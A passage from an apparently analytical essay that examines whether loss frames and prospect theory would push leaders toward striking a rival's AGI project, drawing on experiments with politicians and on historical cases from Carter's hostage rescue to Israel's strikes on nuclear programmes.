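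The researchers read this as a stronger tendency among politicians to escalate after a loss, but the details make that reading less secure. Some participants read that the programme had fallen $50 million short, others $200 million. If past losses drove the decision, the larger shortfall should have drawn more support for continuing. Among the politicians it drew slightly less, 81 per cent compared with 86. Anyone who believed the officials' projection also had a sound reason to continue, since the extra spending would more than pay for itself. Politicians may simply trust such projections more than citizens do. For a strike, the comparable danger would be a leader who believes military briefers when they promise that an attack will recover everything lost through the failed threat.

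The same politicians were also more likely than citizens to support whichever policy the text presented as the status quo. Before a government has threatened sabotage, this preference would favour leaving the rival's project alone. But if the government had announced years earlier that it would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, sabotage might have become the existing policy, and officials could then feel that holding back was the change that needed justifying.

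### Officials and military leaders

Jonathan Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) tested people closer to national security decisions. The participants were political and military leaders attending an executive programme at the Harvard Kennedy School, and people from the Boston area with similar demographic characteristics. They played a game framed as a story of war and peace, repeatedly deciding whether to keep putting real money into a losing cause or stop. Beforehand, Renshon made some of them feel they might lose status, meaning their standing in a hierarchy.

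People who feared losing status put more money into the losing cause on average, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The effect was concentrated among people with little power, who wasted considerably more. The fear did not significantly worsen the decisions of people with a lot of power. The pattern was the same whether Renshon measured power by people's actual authority or by how powerful they felt.

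This is mildly reassuring about a leader whose threat a rival has just defied, since such a leader also stands to lose face. However, a fellow on an executive course risks only a little money and some discomfort in the game, far less than a president risks by backing down in front of the whole world. Renshon also reviews research suggesting that power makes people less loss averse but more overconfident and more likely to ignore advice. Lower loss aversion would not necessarily discourage a strike, because loss aversion often holds leaders back.

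Overconfidence could matter more than the frame. In the earlier example, the loss frame lowered the required chance of success by only nine percentage points. A leader who follows expected value but overestimates his chances by that much will strike in the same cases. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) describes overconfidence as common in many kinds of judgement and cites evidence from 2,000 national security officials. Overconfidence can also strengthen the loss frame's effect, because an overconfident official tends to treat a very likely loss as certain.

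*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Joshua Kertzer, 2022) is a meta-analysis of experiments run on both ordinary citizens and elites, including politicians, soldiers and civil servants. According to *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022), only 19 of its 162 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups' responses. Elites and citizens also held similar views on foreign policy once Kertzer accounted for demographics.

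The result makes it hard to argue that experiments on the public are irrelevant to leaders. It gives less support to the claim that leaders and the public respond identically, because elite samples are usually small and can miss sizeable differences, as the figures for the 154 legislators illustrate. Most of the 162 comparisons also involve treatments other than loss frames. Vis and Stolwijk mention an earlier survey of eighteen behavioural traits relevant to political decisions, which found evidence that experienced and inexperienced decision-makers differ on six. Experience seems to affect some habits of judgement, and the Dutch and early political experiments suggest that distorting probabilities may be one of them.

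### Whether advisers correct the leader

Leaders seldom decide alone, and a common objection to psychological theories of war is that individuals' errors cancel out in groups. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large experiments. They studied three tendencies that can make foreign policy more aggressive: risk seeking in losses; reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because an adversary made it; and intentionality bias, in which people assume that harm was deliberate.

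Groups showed these tendencies as strongly as individuals. Giving one member authority over the decision, rather than giving all members an equal say, made no significant difference. More diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (Harvard Gazette, 2022), Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said the work challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making". Kertzer applied the findings to Vladimir Putin, who he thought might push for riskier military action because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than expected. He did not expect group deliberation to prevent that.

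A real national security council differs from the groups in these experiments in ways that could make its decisions better or worse. Its members know one another, have their own staffs, and can spend days gathering information. They may also focus on different losses. A finance minister might think first of a trade collapse and a general of losing a military lead, whereas group members who have all read the same description start with the same frame.

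Milch et al. (2009) review older experiments by Paese, Bieser and Tubbs, in which people answered problems alone and then in a group, sometimes with the same frame and sometimes with a different one. The results were mixed across four scenarios. In the disease problem, groups that saw the same frame twice showed a stronger framing effect than individuals, at least when the text described gains. If everyone arrives at a meeting having read the same alarming intelligence summary, the discussion might therefore strengthen the effect of the frame instead of correcting it. An adviser who wanted to test the president's reasoning would do better to write a second summary from a different starting point than to invite more people.

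That adviser also has to be willing to speak. McDermott argues that leaders who hold power personally, with few institutions to restrain them, choose advisers for loyalty over competence, and that these advisers rarely challenge them. People who understand a new technology may be absent from such a government or have no influence in it. This is a particular problem when a leader is considering a strike on an AI project, because the best argument against seeing the loss as certain may come from an engineer who doubts that the rival's system works.

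### Games in which one player is about to weaken

None of the experiments so far includes a rival who is growing stronger. Economists and political scientists have studied that situation with bargaining games played for money. Two players divide a prize over several rounds as the balance of strength between them shifts, and either can choose a costly fight. The games come close to the reasoning of Fearon and Powell, in which a declining state attacks because its rival cannot commit to being generous later.

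In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley tested the prediction that a longer future can discourage cooperation when strength is about to shift, because the declining player has more to lose from being weak. People often assume the opposite, since each side in a longer relationship can punish the other later. In the earlier numerical example, the declining state attacked when the later years were worth 300. If they were worth only 80, with the same 60 per cent chance of winning now and the same cost of war, fighting would bring 0.6 × 180 − 20 = 88, less than the 100 the state could accept this year. Participants in Tingley's laboratory played for money, and a higher chance that the game would continue led to more wasteful outcomes, as the theory predicts.

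Other experiments have produced similar results. Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas (2014) found that participants were more likely to choose conflict over a settlement as the future became more important. Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) also found that a commitment problem made costly conflict more likely. In survey experiments that used written accounts of a declining United States, support for force rose as the shift in power became larger and more obvious. But only some respondents reasoned about whether the rival could keep a promise. Others weighed costs and benefits, or looked for a way to deal with the problem without fighting.

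These games are the most direct experimental evidence that people will attack to avoid future weakness. They suggest that a preventive attack would not require an unusual leader if AGI shifted power as quickly as some expect. But they are weak evidence for prospect theory, because a player who maximises expected winnings would attack too. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep all payments and probabilities fixed and change only whether the declining player saw his future share as a loss from what he has now or as a gain over nothing. If players attacked more often when they saw it as a loss, that would be evidence that the loss frame influenced their decision.

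### How far a laboratory choice resembles a strike

The disease problem shows which way people lean, but not how much worse an average outcome they would accept to avoid a certain loss. Both programmes lead to 400 deaths on average, so even a weak bias could decide the choice. A leader who strikes against expected value has to accept a worse average outcome. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas imply that the median student would still gamble if the chance of 600 deaths rose from 67 to 83 per cent, an average of 500 deaths against a certain 400. Neither the original disease problem nor the version for legislators tests whether people would accept a worse average. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 choice between a certain loss of 3,000 pounds and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 does, but the gamble's average loss is only about 7 per cent larger.

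Participants also learn the probabilities from the experimenter. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), for example, told members of parliament that there was a 33 per cent chance that nobody would die and a 66 per cent chance that 600 would. No intelligence agency could estimate the odds of a rival reaching AGI so precisely. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learned the odds by sampling outcomes tended to give rare events too little weight, whereas people who read the probabilities gave them too much. Leaders have lived through decades in which nuclear threats did not end in nuclear war. If they therefore give too little weight to the risk of such a war, they will be less cautious than the experiments with written gambles suggest.

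The experiments also involve much lower stakes than a real crisis. Participants in money games risk sums they can afford to lose, and legislators choosing between programmes in an interview know that no lives depend on their answers. Higher stakes might make a leader focus more on expected outcomes, or might frighten him into accepting a bearable loss. Experiments cannot settle which, because no ethical study could put a participant's country at risk. Role-played crises reproduce more of the pressure, but their players also know that the war is not real.

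Random assignment lets a researcher conclude that the wording caused the difference in choices, because chance alone decided who read which version. It does not solve Levy's problem of finding a leader's own reference point. Vieider and Vis (2019), in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, treat reference dependence as one of the theory's two central notions. Experiments on politicians test this part of the theory most often, but the researcher chooses the reference point.

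As of October 2026, there appears to be no published survey experiment asking either officials or the public about attacking a foreign AI facility. The closest work concerns nuclear programmes. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Britons and Americans whether they would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Support was more than ten percentage points lower in both countries when the target was a democracy. Public support for a strike on an AI project might likewise depend on who was building the system. However, the survey was not about loss frames, and the country in its scenario could not retaliate with a nuclear weapon because it had not yet built one.

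A survey on AI could test prospect theory against expected value with a small change of wording. Using the earlier numbers, it would tell some officials that waiting means a certain loss of 40 units, and others that it means a 95 per cent chance of losing 42.1. It would tell all of them that a strike has a 55 per cent chance of success and that failure means losing 100. Expected value favours waiting in both versions, because a strike would need a 60 per cent chance of success to match waiting. Prospect theory, with the 1992 parameters, predicts that the first group will choose to strike and the second to wait.

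## Historical studies of leaders who faced losses

Real crises have the stakes that experiments lack, but historians cannot assign leaders to face gains or losses. Political scientists who apply prospect theory to history therefore have to establish what a leader regarded as normal and whether he thought he had fallen below it. They then rank his options by risk and check whether he took the riskier ones when he faced losses. They already know what he chose, which can bias their judgement of how he saw his situation and how risky his options were.

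### Carter and the hostages in Iran

In *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, McDermott (1998) applied this method to two decisions each by Presidents Eisenhower and Carter, one made under gains and one under losses. To judge whether a president faced gains or losses, she consulted opinion polls, votes in Congress, memoirs, diaries and records of meetings. She compared this to reading a thermometer, because if it is a hundred degrees outside, one can assume a person is hot without knowing much about him.

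She ranked the options by comparing the spread of their outcomes. Policy A is riskier than policy B if it could turn out better than B and could also turn out worse. This method only requires ordering the outcomes from best to worst, so it partly avoids O'Neill's objection that political outcomes have no units.

McDermott's clearest case of loss is Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in April 1980. Iranian students had seized the US embassy in Tehran the previous November, and 53 Americans were still captive when negotiations collapsed on 1 April. Carter had led Ronald Reagan two to one in the polls in December, but by March he was behind, and 60 per cent of Americans thought he was too soft on Iran. The table summarises how she describes Carter's five options.

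| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Iran eventually frees the hostages | The captivity drags on and Carter looks weak |
| Sanctions | Iran frees them somewhat sooner | Iran harms them in retaliation |
| Rescue mission | Immediate freedom and restored prestige | Dead hostages, a hostile region, a lost election |
| Mining Iran's harbours | Iran frees them under pressure | Escalation and Soviet involvement |
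| All-out attack | The attack satisfies public anger | The same as for mining, but more likely |

McDermott coded the rescue mission as the riskiest option because it had the best possible outcome and one of the worst. Carter's advisers had ranked its risk in the middle, below mining Iran's harbors and an all-out attack. Her measure gives a different order because it ignores how likely each outcome is. It rates an all-out attack as less risky than the rescue partly because even a successful attack would have gained little.

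The raid needed six working helicopters, but only five of the eight reached the meeting point in the desert fit to continue, so Carter cancelled the mission. Eight servicemen then died when a departing helicopter hit a transport plane.

The argument among Carter's advisers is better evidence for prospect theory than the raid itself. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance judged the options by lives lost. No hostage had died, and he had more or less accepted the captivity as the status quo, so he wanted to wait. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, judged the options by American prestige, which was suffering. Carter was usually closer to Vance, but this time he sided with Brzezinski, and Vance resigned. McDermott argues that Carter and Brzezinski agreed because both saw a loss to recover. But Gary Sick, one of Carter's aides, thought Carter had already moved towards Brzezinski after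 the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

Expected value might also have favoured the raid, depending on what Carter believed. Even after it failed, he wrote in his diary that the team had had every possibility of success. If he had thought so beforehand, he was overconfident, and he could have ordered the mission without any taste for risk. McDermott concludes that sanctions and negotiation had the higher expected value, partly because they eventually brought the hostages home, but Carter could not have known in April that they would. He was also running for re-election, so the raid might have been worth the risk to him politically even if it was a poor gamble for the country.

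### Eisenhower and the Suez Canal

McDermott's contrasting case is the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the canal, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt. Eisenhower refused to join them and withheld loans and oil from Britain and France until they agreed to pull out.

McDermott classifies Eisenhower as secure during the Suez crisis. He won re-election during the crisis by 457 electoral votes to 73, and Congress had voted his way 79 per cent of the time in his first term. The British and French leaders still judged their position against the days when they controlled the canal, and they gambled to get it back. Eisenhower seems to have expected similar risk-taking from Moscow. He worried that the Soviet leaders might try "any wild adventure" because their policy in Eastern Europe was failing.

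It is hard to attribute the difference between the allies to their frames, because their interests also differed. The United States had almost no money in the canal company and depended much less on Middle Eastern oil, so L in the strike rule was smaller for Washington than for London. McDermott concedes that prospect theory may add nothing when a secure leader cautiously picks the option with the highest expected value. Some of her evidence that Eisenhower was secure also came from the decision she wanted to explain, since she cites his popularity abroad during the crisis and attributes part of it to his Suez policy.

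British ministers were optimistic as well as aggrieved. An American diplomat reported from London that they had convinced themselves a military operation would be quick and cheap. As with Carter, either the feeling of loss or the inflated estimate of success could have led to the gamble.

McDermott's closest approach to a controlled comparison uses Carter's decisions about whether to admit the exiled Shah of Iran to the United States. Carter refused in early 1979, when his own position was fairly good. In October, after his position had worsened, he let the Shah in, knowing that Iranians might retaliate against Americans. Comparing a leader with himself is one of the methods O'Neill recommended. But by October Carter had also learned that the Shah was seriously ill, which gave him a humanitarian reason to change his mind.

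### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the closest historical match to a threatened strike on a nuclear power's project. On 4 September, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba, unaware that its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had decided months earlier to send them. Kennedy meant to deter a deployment, but it was already under way, so he could succeed only by making Khrushchev reverse it.

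Kennedy met his advisers on 16 October to discuss photographs of the missile sites, and told them he should have said a month earlier that the United States didn't care. He thought that doing nothing would increase the danger because he had said the country would not accept the missiles.

Haas (2001), in *Prospect theory and the cuban missile crisis*, tested prospect theory against expected utility for the main decisions on both sides. He used newly released American and Soviet records to estimate the benefits, costs and chances of success that each leader saw in his options before he chose. He then used game-theoretic models to work out what expected utility would favour, which is better than counting any dangerous choice as risk seeking. He looked for excessive risks where the leaders felt they were losing and the probabilities were moderate to high, because prospect theory makes a different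 prediction for small probabilities. He found such risks in the most important decisions of both Kennedy and Khrushchev.

Kennedy's estimate of the danger seems to support Haas. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the chance of war between one in three and even. If he believed that when he acted, his policy made sense in terms of expected value only if living with the missiles was at least a third as bad as the war he feared. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, did not think the missiles changed the military balance much.

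However, Kennedy didn't think inaction was safe. He argued that a compromise would lower the risk of war at first but raise it later, and he expected Khrushchev to turn to Berlin next. If he thought backing down made war more likely in the end, he was choosing the smaller chance of the same catastrophe. That choice is the same under prospect theory and expected value, as in the earlier example where waiting and striking risked an equal loss. Haas's result therefore depends on how much of this later danger his baseline includes and whether Kennedy's fear of it was reasonable.

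The danger may have been greater than Kennedy knew. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven’t Got But One More Day'*, modelled the crisis as a game in which both sides lost control of the risk, and found that the probability of nuclear war was as high as 60 per cent. They took their parameters from historical studies, so the figure doesn't show what either leader believed. According to Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, early accounts praised Kennedy's brilliant management, but later research depicts "a dangerous draw" that owed much to late compromise and luck. It emerged decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. A researcher who codes an air strike as extremely risky because of those weapons is using information that Kennedy didn't have.

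### Why Kennedy chose a blockade

On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy leaned towards bombing the missile sites. By 20 October he preferred a naval blockade, and the next day the air commander told him that even a successful attack was not certain to destroy every missile. One surviving missile might have reached an American city. Kim and Martín (2021) use Kennedy's tapes in *At the Brink of Nuclear War* to examine whether a state can violently punish a challenger that has nuclear weapons. They start from recent research that finds such punishment infeasible in most cases, partly because the challenger can strike back and partly because the punisher deters itself.

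Kennedy had publicly committed himself and believed he faced a serious loss, yet he did not attack. A theory in which a leader can only accept a loss or attack would not account for what he did. Adding a middle option to the earlier example shows how much such an option can matter.

Suppose waiting means a certain loss of 40 units, and a strike has a 55 per cent chance of averting that loss but loses 100 if it fails. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the leader strikes. Now suppose he can also apply pressure short of an attack. If the pressure works, he loses nothing. If it fails, he is 10 units worse off than if he had waited, because he has been defied again. With the same parameters, he prefers pressure to the strike once its chance of working exceeds about 10 per cent. A leader who follows expected value would want a 20 per cent chance before trying it. The loss frame therefore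 still makes the leader more willing to gamble, but he gambles on pressure that is unlikely to work rather than on an attack.

Pressure may only postpone the strike. If the pressure fails, the certain loss will have grown from 40 to 50 units, and the leader will then accept a strike with a 36 per cent chance of success. Kennedy came close to this point. The blockade did not stop work on the missiles already in Cuba, and on 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to retaliate for such an attack, and an invasion force was gathering, but he held back. That night his brother secretly told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev announced a withdrawal the next morning.

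Kennedy's last decision in the Cuban missile crisis fits poorly with the idea that mounting losses make leaders gamble. He was worse off than a week before, and he agreed to give up American missiles in Turkey to reduce the risk of war. But the concession was small because those missiles were obsolete, and keeping it secret spared him public embarrassment. The deal also removed the Soviet missiles from Cuba, which returned him to the position he had started from.

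A government whose threat against an AI project has failed could try the equivalent of a blockade by cutting off chips, imposing sanctions or covertly sabotaging a training run. Any of these could greatly reduce the inclination to bomb that a loss frame creates. Kennedy could see whether his pressure had worked, because his aircraft photographed the missile sites and later the ships that carried the missiles away. A government that asks a rival to stop a training run would struggle to get comparable proof, and might wrongly conclude that its pressure had failed.

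### Germany in 1914

In July 1914 German leaders backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had been urging war sooner rather than later because he expected victory to be impossible once Russia completed its rearmament, which was due around 1917. This is the standard example of preventive motivation, and the rational theory explains it easily.

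Prospect theory would explain Germany's decision to risk war in July 1914 by its leaders' belief that the country would otherwise certainly decline. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, reportedly called his policy a leap into the dark, which suggests that he disliked his odds and gambled anyway. The phrase comes from the diary of his assistant Kurt Riezler, and historians have disputed whether Riezler later rewrote the July entries. Bethmann also hoped that Russia would stay out, which would have given Germany a diplomatic victory without a general war. Like Kennedy, he thought he was choosing an option short of the worst. When it became clear late in July that Britain would probably fight, he briefly tried to restrain Vienna. He acted too late, but his response fits an expected-value account, because war had become more dangerous for Germany.

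Jack Snyder's "Better Now Than Later" (2014) identifies a problem for the rational account. All the continental great powers, not only Germany, thought 1914 a favourable moment to fight and were pessimistic about waiting. If Germany was declining relative to Russia, Russia should have wanted to delay. Snyder argues that Fearon's main explanations for war, including the commitment problem, cannot account for this shared preference for fighting sooner. He attributes it partly to power having many dimensions, which makes it hard to assess, and partly to governments trying to stop unfavourable shifts through coercive diplomacy, which left them to choose between war now and war later.

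Prospect theory could supply another answer. Two rivals cannot both be losing power relative to each other, but both can feel that they have lost ground. Austria-Hungary remembered Serbia's gains in the Balkan wars, and Russia remembered backing down over Bosnia in 1909. To show that this mattered, historians would need documents in which leaders admitted that the odds were poor and gave past humiliations as a reason to fight anyway. If the documents mostly contain confident military estimates, Snyder's explanation is better. Two countries competing in AI could also each conclude that their best moment was passing, for example if one led in chips and the other in electricity or engineers.

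### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. When its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, froze Japanese assets and in effect cut off the oil. Washington wanted Japan to leave China. Japan's leaders could accept something like those terms, run out of oil within about two years, or fight a country whose economy was several times larger.

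Japan's leaders described the choice almost as a prospect theorist would. According to the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, the navy's chief of staff told the emperor that Japan was like a patient who would slowly decline without an operation but might be saved by a dangerous one. Jeffrey Taliaferro's *Balancing Risks* (2004) argues that great powers take such gambles in distant regions to avoid losing power and prestige, and that their leaders measure those losses against the position they expect to hold. Japan's leaders expected to dominate East Asia, so even a peaceful settlement looked like a defeat to them.

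The political scientist Scott Sagan defended the opposite view in 1988, arguing that war was a rational choice between two repugnant alternatives. Whether he is right depends on how bad Japan's leaders thought submission would be. If they thought it as bad as defeat, they had nothing to lose by fighting, and both expected value and prospect theory predict war at any chance of success. If they thought it 70 per cent as bad, expected value requires a 30 per cent chance of success, and prospect theory's 1992 formulas require about 14 per cent. Only a recorded estimate between those figures would favour prospect theory. The navy's leaders said they could fight well for a year or two and could promise nothing after that, which can't be converted into a probability.

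Japanese leaders' treatment of the past may be more revealing. Hideki Tojo, the war minister who succeeded Konoe as prime minister, argued that withdrawing from China would throw away what Japanese soldiers had died for. Past deaths don't change the expected value of a future policy, but they do matter to someone who, as prospect theory describes, counts recent conquests as possessions and compares every offer with them. Tojo also argued that withdrawal would endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea, so even his case combined concern for past losses with a calculation about future ones.

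In 1941 the United States also used a measure short of war, an oil embargo, to try to restrain Japan. The embargo turned a gradual problem into a deadline and helped to put Japan's leaders in a loss frame, and they responded by attacking. The record on intermediate measures therefore includes this failure as well as Kennedy's blockade.

### Resolve in trade disputes

Case studies cover a few dramatic decisions, often chosen because they looked strange to a researcher. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve*, by Jeffrey Berejikian and Bryan Early, partly avoids this problem by examining 100 disputes. It measured resolve by how hard American officials fought and how long they held out, and it framed each dispute in terms of gains or losses according to its purpose. The journalist Shankar Vedantam explained in an interview carried by WSHU (2013) that some disputes were about possible gains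 for American companies, while others concerned companies that were already losing market share and jobs.

This coding is useful because it lets a researcher classify a dispute as defensive or acquisitive without looking at how stubborn the negotiators later became. In comments published by the University of Georgia, Berejikian said that rational officials would fight hardest where they expect to gain most, but that officials do not behave this way.

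Lobbying could account for part of the result. When a company is losing sales, its employees and shareholders will complain to Congress, whereas nobody yet holds the jobs that a new market might create. *THE EFFECTS OF LOSS AVERSION ON TRADE POLICY* reports evidence of loss aversion in the formation of lobbies, and estimates that losses count about twice as much as gains in trade protection. American negotiators might therefore be responding to loss-averse voters and firms without having strong feelings of their own about the losses. A president deciding on a strike could face similar pressure, but the threatened loss from a foreign AGI would have no such obvious victims until it happened.

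The study's measure also limits how well its findings apply to war. Holding out longer in defence of a market shows that officials value what they have, but not that they prefer a gamble to a certain loss of equal size, which is the part of prospect theory that predicts a strike. Trade disputes also differ from a strike because a negotiator can end one at any time, while a president cannot take back a bombing.

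### Threats look larger and so does one's own strength

Johnson and Tierney (2019), in *Bad World*, place loss aversion within a broader tendency that psychologists call the negativity bias, in which bad events and information affect people more strongly than good ones of the same size. They argue that this bias leads states to overreact to signs of danger before a conflict, cling to what they have during the fighting, and remember failures more than successes afterwards.

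Their opening illustration is the Iraq war. The American government exaggerated the threat from Iraqi weapons in 2003. When the occupation went badly, President George W. Bush sent tens of thousands more troops instead of accepting a loss. Later, the memory of failure made the Obama administration wary of similar interventions, so the bias does not always favour war. A president whose predecessor had ordered a disastrous strike would probably need much more persuading to order another.

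Johnson and Tierney reconcile the bias with overconfidence by arguing that people pay too much attention to bad news about the world and other states, but also to good news about themselves. Leaders can therefore exaggerate both a danger and their ability to remove it. Johnson and Tierney add that overconfidence is especially likely when war seems imminent, which would include the days after a rival has defied a threat.

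A leader with these two biases could order a mistaken strike even if he weighs expected harms correctly. Suppose that a rival's project has a 40 per cent chance of leading to domination, that domination would do 100 units of harm, and that a strike has a 50 per cent chance of averting it. The strike is then justified only if it does no more than 20 units of harm. A leader who overestimates both probabilities by ten points will accept up to 30. He looks like a gambler to an outside observer, but his only error is in his estimates of the probabilities. Evidence for a general negativity bias is therefore a reason to expect more mistaken strikes, but it does not confirm that people seek risk when facing losses.

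The evidence for threat inflation may also be one-sided. Johnson and Tierney note that scholars have written a great deal about exaggerated threats and almost nothing claiming a general tendency to underestimate them. Scholars may find needless wars more interesting than misjudgements that led to no major event. Well-known cases of underestimation include the American failure to expect an attack on Pearl Harbor.

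### Inferring the frame from the choice

The main criticism of this literature is that its reasoning can be circular, because researchers can infer the loss frame from the risky choice it is supposed to explain. Nearly any leader in a crisis has lost something, so researchers can almost always find evidence of a loss. If Carter had decided to wait, a researcher could have written that he had accepted the hostages' captivity, as McDermott writes of Vance.

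McDermott saw the danger and measured the frame separately from the risk, using polls and election results that did not depend on what Carter decided. But she chose her cases because the president's behaviour seemed anomalous, and she says that she did not set out to test prospect theory against rational choice. Books such as *Prospect theory and foreign policy analysis in the Asia Pacific*, whose cases include North Korea's nuclear weapons and China's policy towards Taiwan, have extended the approach to other countries. More cases of risk taking add little evidence for the theory unless researchers also count the leaders who faced losses and stayed cautious. In 1989, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev faced one of the largest losses of any modern leader but did not use force to keep the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe.

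Other researchers have dealt with parts of the problem. Haas's baseline guards against calling a risk excessive merely because it was large. Berejikian and Early inferred the frame from the subject of a dispute. A stricter study could give coders only documents written before a leader had settled on an option, and withhold any information about what he did. The coders would classify his frame, and others would separately estimate the expected value of his options. Researchers would compare the results with his choice only after both steps were complete. The sample would have to include crises that ended quietly.

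Even that design would leave coders to judge how a leader saw his situation, which is the hardest part, because polls, budgets and troop counts describe only the situation itself. Vance and Brzezinski read the same cables about the hostages in Iran, but Vance thought the United States could wait and Brzezinski thought it was being humiliated. A coder using only external indicators from April 1980 would have put both men in the same frame and so misclassified one of them.

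## Nuclear programmes that were attacked and those that were spared

Governments have several times considered destroying a rival's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon that would reduce their own power. Some attacked and others held back, so researchers can compare leaders who feared a similar loss but chose differently, which they cannot do by studying a single crisis.

### Which programmes states attack

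Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and only uses of force intended to delay the bomb.

States were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when they had fought the target state before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policies diverged. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter attackers.

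Considering an attack and carrying one out seem to have somewhat different causes. In a later summary, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) explained that governments are much more likely to consider attacking an autocracy than a democracy, but that an actual attack typically requires a history of violent conflict.

Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and reproduced Fuhrmann and Kreps' estimate for violent conflict. The estimate is 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Rerunning the code doesn't check the historical judgements behind the data, such as which discussions counted as serious.

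The finding about retaliation probably does not extend to AI. If it did, fear of war would not restrain a government that felt threatened enough. But most of the attacks took place during wars that had already begun, when the enemy was retaliating anyway and bombing a reactor added little to the harm the attacker suffered. Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime attacks between 1941 and 2012, and one of those came after their statistical data end. The data also leave out targets with nuclear weapons, so they cannot show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks.

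Fuhrmann gives retaliation more importance in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of individual cases. He writes that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. He also acknowledges that many such considerations were insignificant in the statistical analysis.

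### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for civilian use and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said afterwards that if Israel had waited, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and "this country and this people would have been lost" in "another Holocaust".

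Begin was describing a nearly certain loss of everything, the situation in which prospect theory most strongly predicts a gamble. But he said this after the raid, when foreign governments were condemning it and an Israeli election was three weeks away. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services had opposed the attack, so the same evidence had not convinced them that waiting was intolerable.

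The attack was also a fairly good bet. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq had one main facility and was not on the verge of building a weapon. Iraq was already fighting Iran, which limited its ability to retaliate against Israel. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and France then declined to help the programme further.

The longer-term effect of the raid on Osiraq is disputed. It may have delayed one route to a bomb while making Iraq more determined to find another. Iraq moved to secret uranium enrichment, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who drew on Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the raid had prompted a determined weapons programme where earlier efforts had lacked direction. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because its planners didn't know they existed.

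The Syrian case allows an unusually close comparison because two governments considered bombing the same building. In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir that the US Air Force could have destroyed it, "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". He refused, and Israel destroyed the reactor that September.

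Both leaders expected an attack to succeed, so feasibility does not explain why they differed. According to Bush, Olmert called the reactor an existential issue for Israel. A Syrian bomb would have been a serious setback for the United States but not a threat to its survival. Bush's intelligence chiefs also had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme beyond the reactor. After the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003, acting on a doubtful estimate would have harmed Bush more than it harmed Olmert.

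Prospect theory could explain the difference if only Olmert was in a loss frame. The strike rule from earlier, p × q × L > C, explains it equally well, because the loss L was larger for Israel and the political cost C was larger for the United States.

Olmert also reduced the risk of retaliation. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018, which let President Bashar al-Assad avoid a public humiliation he might have felt bound to avenge. Syria bulldozed the site and did not retaliate. Few governments condemned Israel. A state that sabotages an AI project might hope for the same outcome if both governments prefer to keep quiet.

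### Iran in June 2025

Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said for many years that Iran's nuclear programme threatened Israel with destruction before he attacked it. In 2012 he said, "I will never let my people live in the shadow of annihilation." That year, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack less likely than the news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly and Iran had spread its programme over many sites, some of them possibly secret.

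By then the United States and Israel had already attacked the programme covertly. Before its discovery in 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged perhaps a thousand of the centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. According to the journalist David Sanger, American officials hoped the operation would also persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran. Iran replaced the centrifuges and did not go to war over the attack. Stuxnet is the closest precedent for corrupting a rival's AI training run, and the attackers chose it while holding back from an air attack.

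Israel bombed Iran on 13 June 2025. In *Operation Rising Lion*, the speech announcing the attack, Netanyahu (2025) described a threat to Israel's "very survival". He said that Iran had enriched enough uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken new steps towards making a weapon. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one.

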